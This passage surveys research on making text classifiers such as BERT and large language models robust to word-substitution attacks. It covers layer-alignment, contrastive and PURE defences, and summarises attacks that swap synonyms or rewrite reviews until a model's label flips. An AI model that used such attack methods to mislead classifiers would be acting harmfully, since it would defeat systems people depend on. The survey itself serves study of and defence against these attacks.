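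When a model reads words in context, one can also measure the distance between an original text's vector and its altered version's vector after the last layer, just before the final classification. The final step computes the label from this vector alone, so two texts with different labels must have different vectors. By the bound from the single-word case, the vectors are at least $m/K$ apart, where $m$ is the margin of the original text and $K$ is the steepness of the final step. Finding that adversarial texts lie far from their originals in the last layer is therefore weak evidence about what caused the distance. Reducing the distance by training is more informative.

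Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, compared the two groups of texts as a whole. In BERT's late layers, reworded film reviews formed clusters of their own, separate from those of the originals. The researchers measured the separation with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move the points of one group to turn it into the other. They then added a penalty to the loss,

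$$L_{\text{base}} + \lambda L_{\text{dist}},$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $L_{\text{dist}}$ measures how differently the original and altered texts are distributed, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Existing attacks supply the altered texts. For $L_{\text{dist}}$ they tried several measures, including one that compares averages of the features and one that compares how the features vary together.

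After this training, the two groups overlapped much more, and the model classified 118 more reviews correctly in the sample Formento and colleagues plotted. They report state-of-the-art robustness for BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets, and say the benefit carries over to attacks that take their synonyms from other word embeddings, even when few of the substitutions overlap. If so, aligning the late layers avoids the main weakness of FTML, which protects only the pairs on its list.

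Adversarial training in the style of Miyato and colleagues shifts the word vectors by a small, fixed amount. Formento and colleagues work with whole texts because, they argue, real substitutions often move the vectors further, so an attacker can reach parts of the space that the training never covered.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, pull individual texts together. Yang and colleagues had rejected this idea for FTML because a text has too many rewordings. Meng and colleagues get round the problem by searching for one bad rewording per text, using a version of the geometry-inspired attack that Meng had developed with Wattenhofer. If $z$ is the vector of the original text and $z'$ that of the rewording, the loss is

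$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z' / \tau}}{\sum_k e^{z \cdot z_k / \tau}},$$

where the vectors $z_k$ belong to the rewording and many other texts, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss falls when the original is more similar to its rewording than to the other texts.

This training uses no labels, so it can't improve robustness by grouping texts according to the opinion they express. Meng and colleagues report that it still made BERT more robust to four attacks and brought the vectors of original and adversarial texts closer together. Combining it with adversarial training gave better results than adversarial training alone. It is unclear which layer is responsible, because training can bring two text vectors together by moving the static vectors of synonyms, by changing how the layers use context, or by both.

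A more recent method changes the geometry of the last layer without comparing originals and rewordings at all. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, call it PURE. For each text, it stacks the final vectors of all the word pieces in a matrix $X$, finds the direction $v_1$ along which they have the largest combined length, and removes that component:

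$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1) v_1^{\top}.$$

Suppose a text has the three vectors $(4, 1)$, $(4, -1)$ and $(4, 0)$. Their dominant direction is the first axis. Removing it takes away the large component the words share and leaves only their differences, $(0, 1)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(0, 0)$. PURE then combines the vectors into one for the whole text, and the model trains as usual with this step built in.

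The researchers expect an embedding without a dominant direction to have fewer weak spots. The effect can also be described in terms of distance, since removing the same direction from two vectors never pushes them further apart and brings them closer if they differed along it. But PURE computes $v_1$ separately for each text, so a substitution can change the direction, and later training can enlarge the remaining differences. The method also does not specifically pull synonyms together.

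In tests on eight datasets, PURE improved robustness in most tasks, with clean accuracy similar to that of other methods. Removing more than one direction made clean accuracy drop sharply. The preprint, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), lists the attacks as TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, which also misspells words, and notes that the testing software has limited support for newer attacks. The results support the view that the geometry of the deeper layers affects robustness, but the tests didn't examine whether synonyms have to be close together there.

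### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a review without training on labelled reviews. The user gives it the review and asks it to answer "positive" or "negative". Like BERT, it starts from a static table of vectors for word pieces. Its training data usually contains far more text than BERT's, so it may recognise rare senses that BERT would miss, such as "topping" for "excellent".

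Researchers have adapted word substitution to these models. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack that uses a model's stated confidence to guide its word choices when output probabilities are unavailable. The paper compares it with three other attacks. One instructs the model to replace words in a text with synonyms, then has the same model classify the result, and repeats this until the label changes, up to twenty times. SSPAttack replaces many words at once and then restores as many of the originals as it can. TextHoaxer also starts by changing many words, then uses counter-fitted vectors to represent the difference between the original text and the altered one.

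*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write adversarial texts, rather than only substituting synonyms. It tests GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four sensitive classification tasks, and reports that the texts also work against models that weren't used to create them. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones. The attacks can rewrite a text freely, so their success gives no direct information about the distance between a word and its synonym.

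No study seems to have measured how far apart the swapped words lie in a large language model's own embedding and compared that distance with the success of the substitution. TextHoaxer uses word vectors, but they come from a separate embedding, so they can't show where the attacked model places the words. Outsiders can't measure these distances in GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its weights. Meta has released the weights of Llama-3-70B, so anyone with enough computing power could take substitutions that readers accept as synonyms and measure the distances in the input table and the deeper layers. They could then check whether distant pairs change more labels than equally rare pairs that lie close together.
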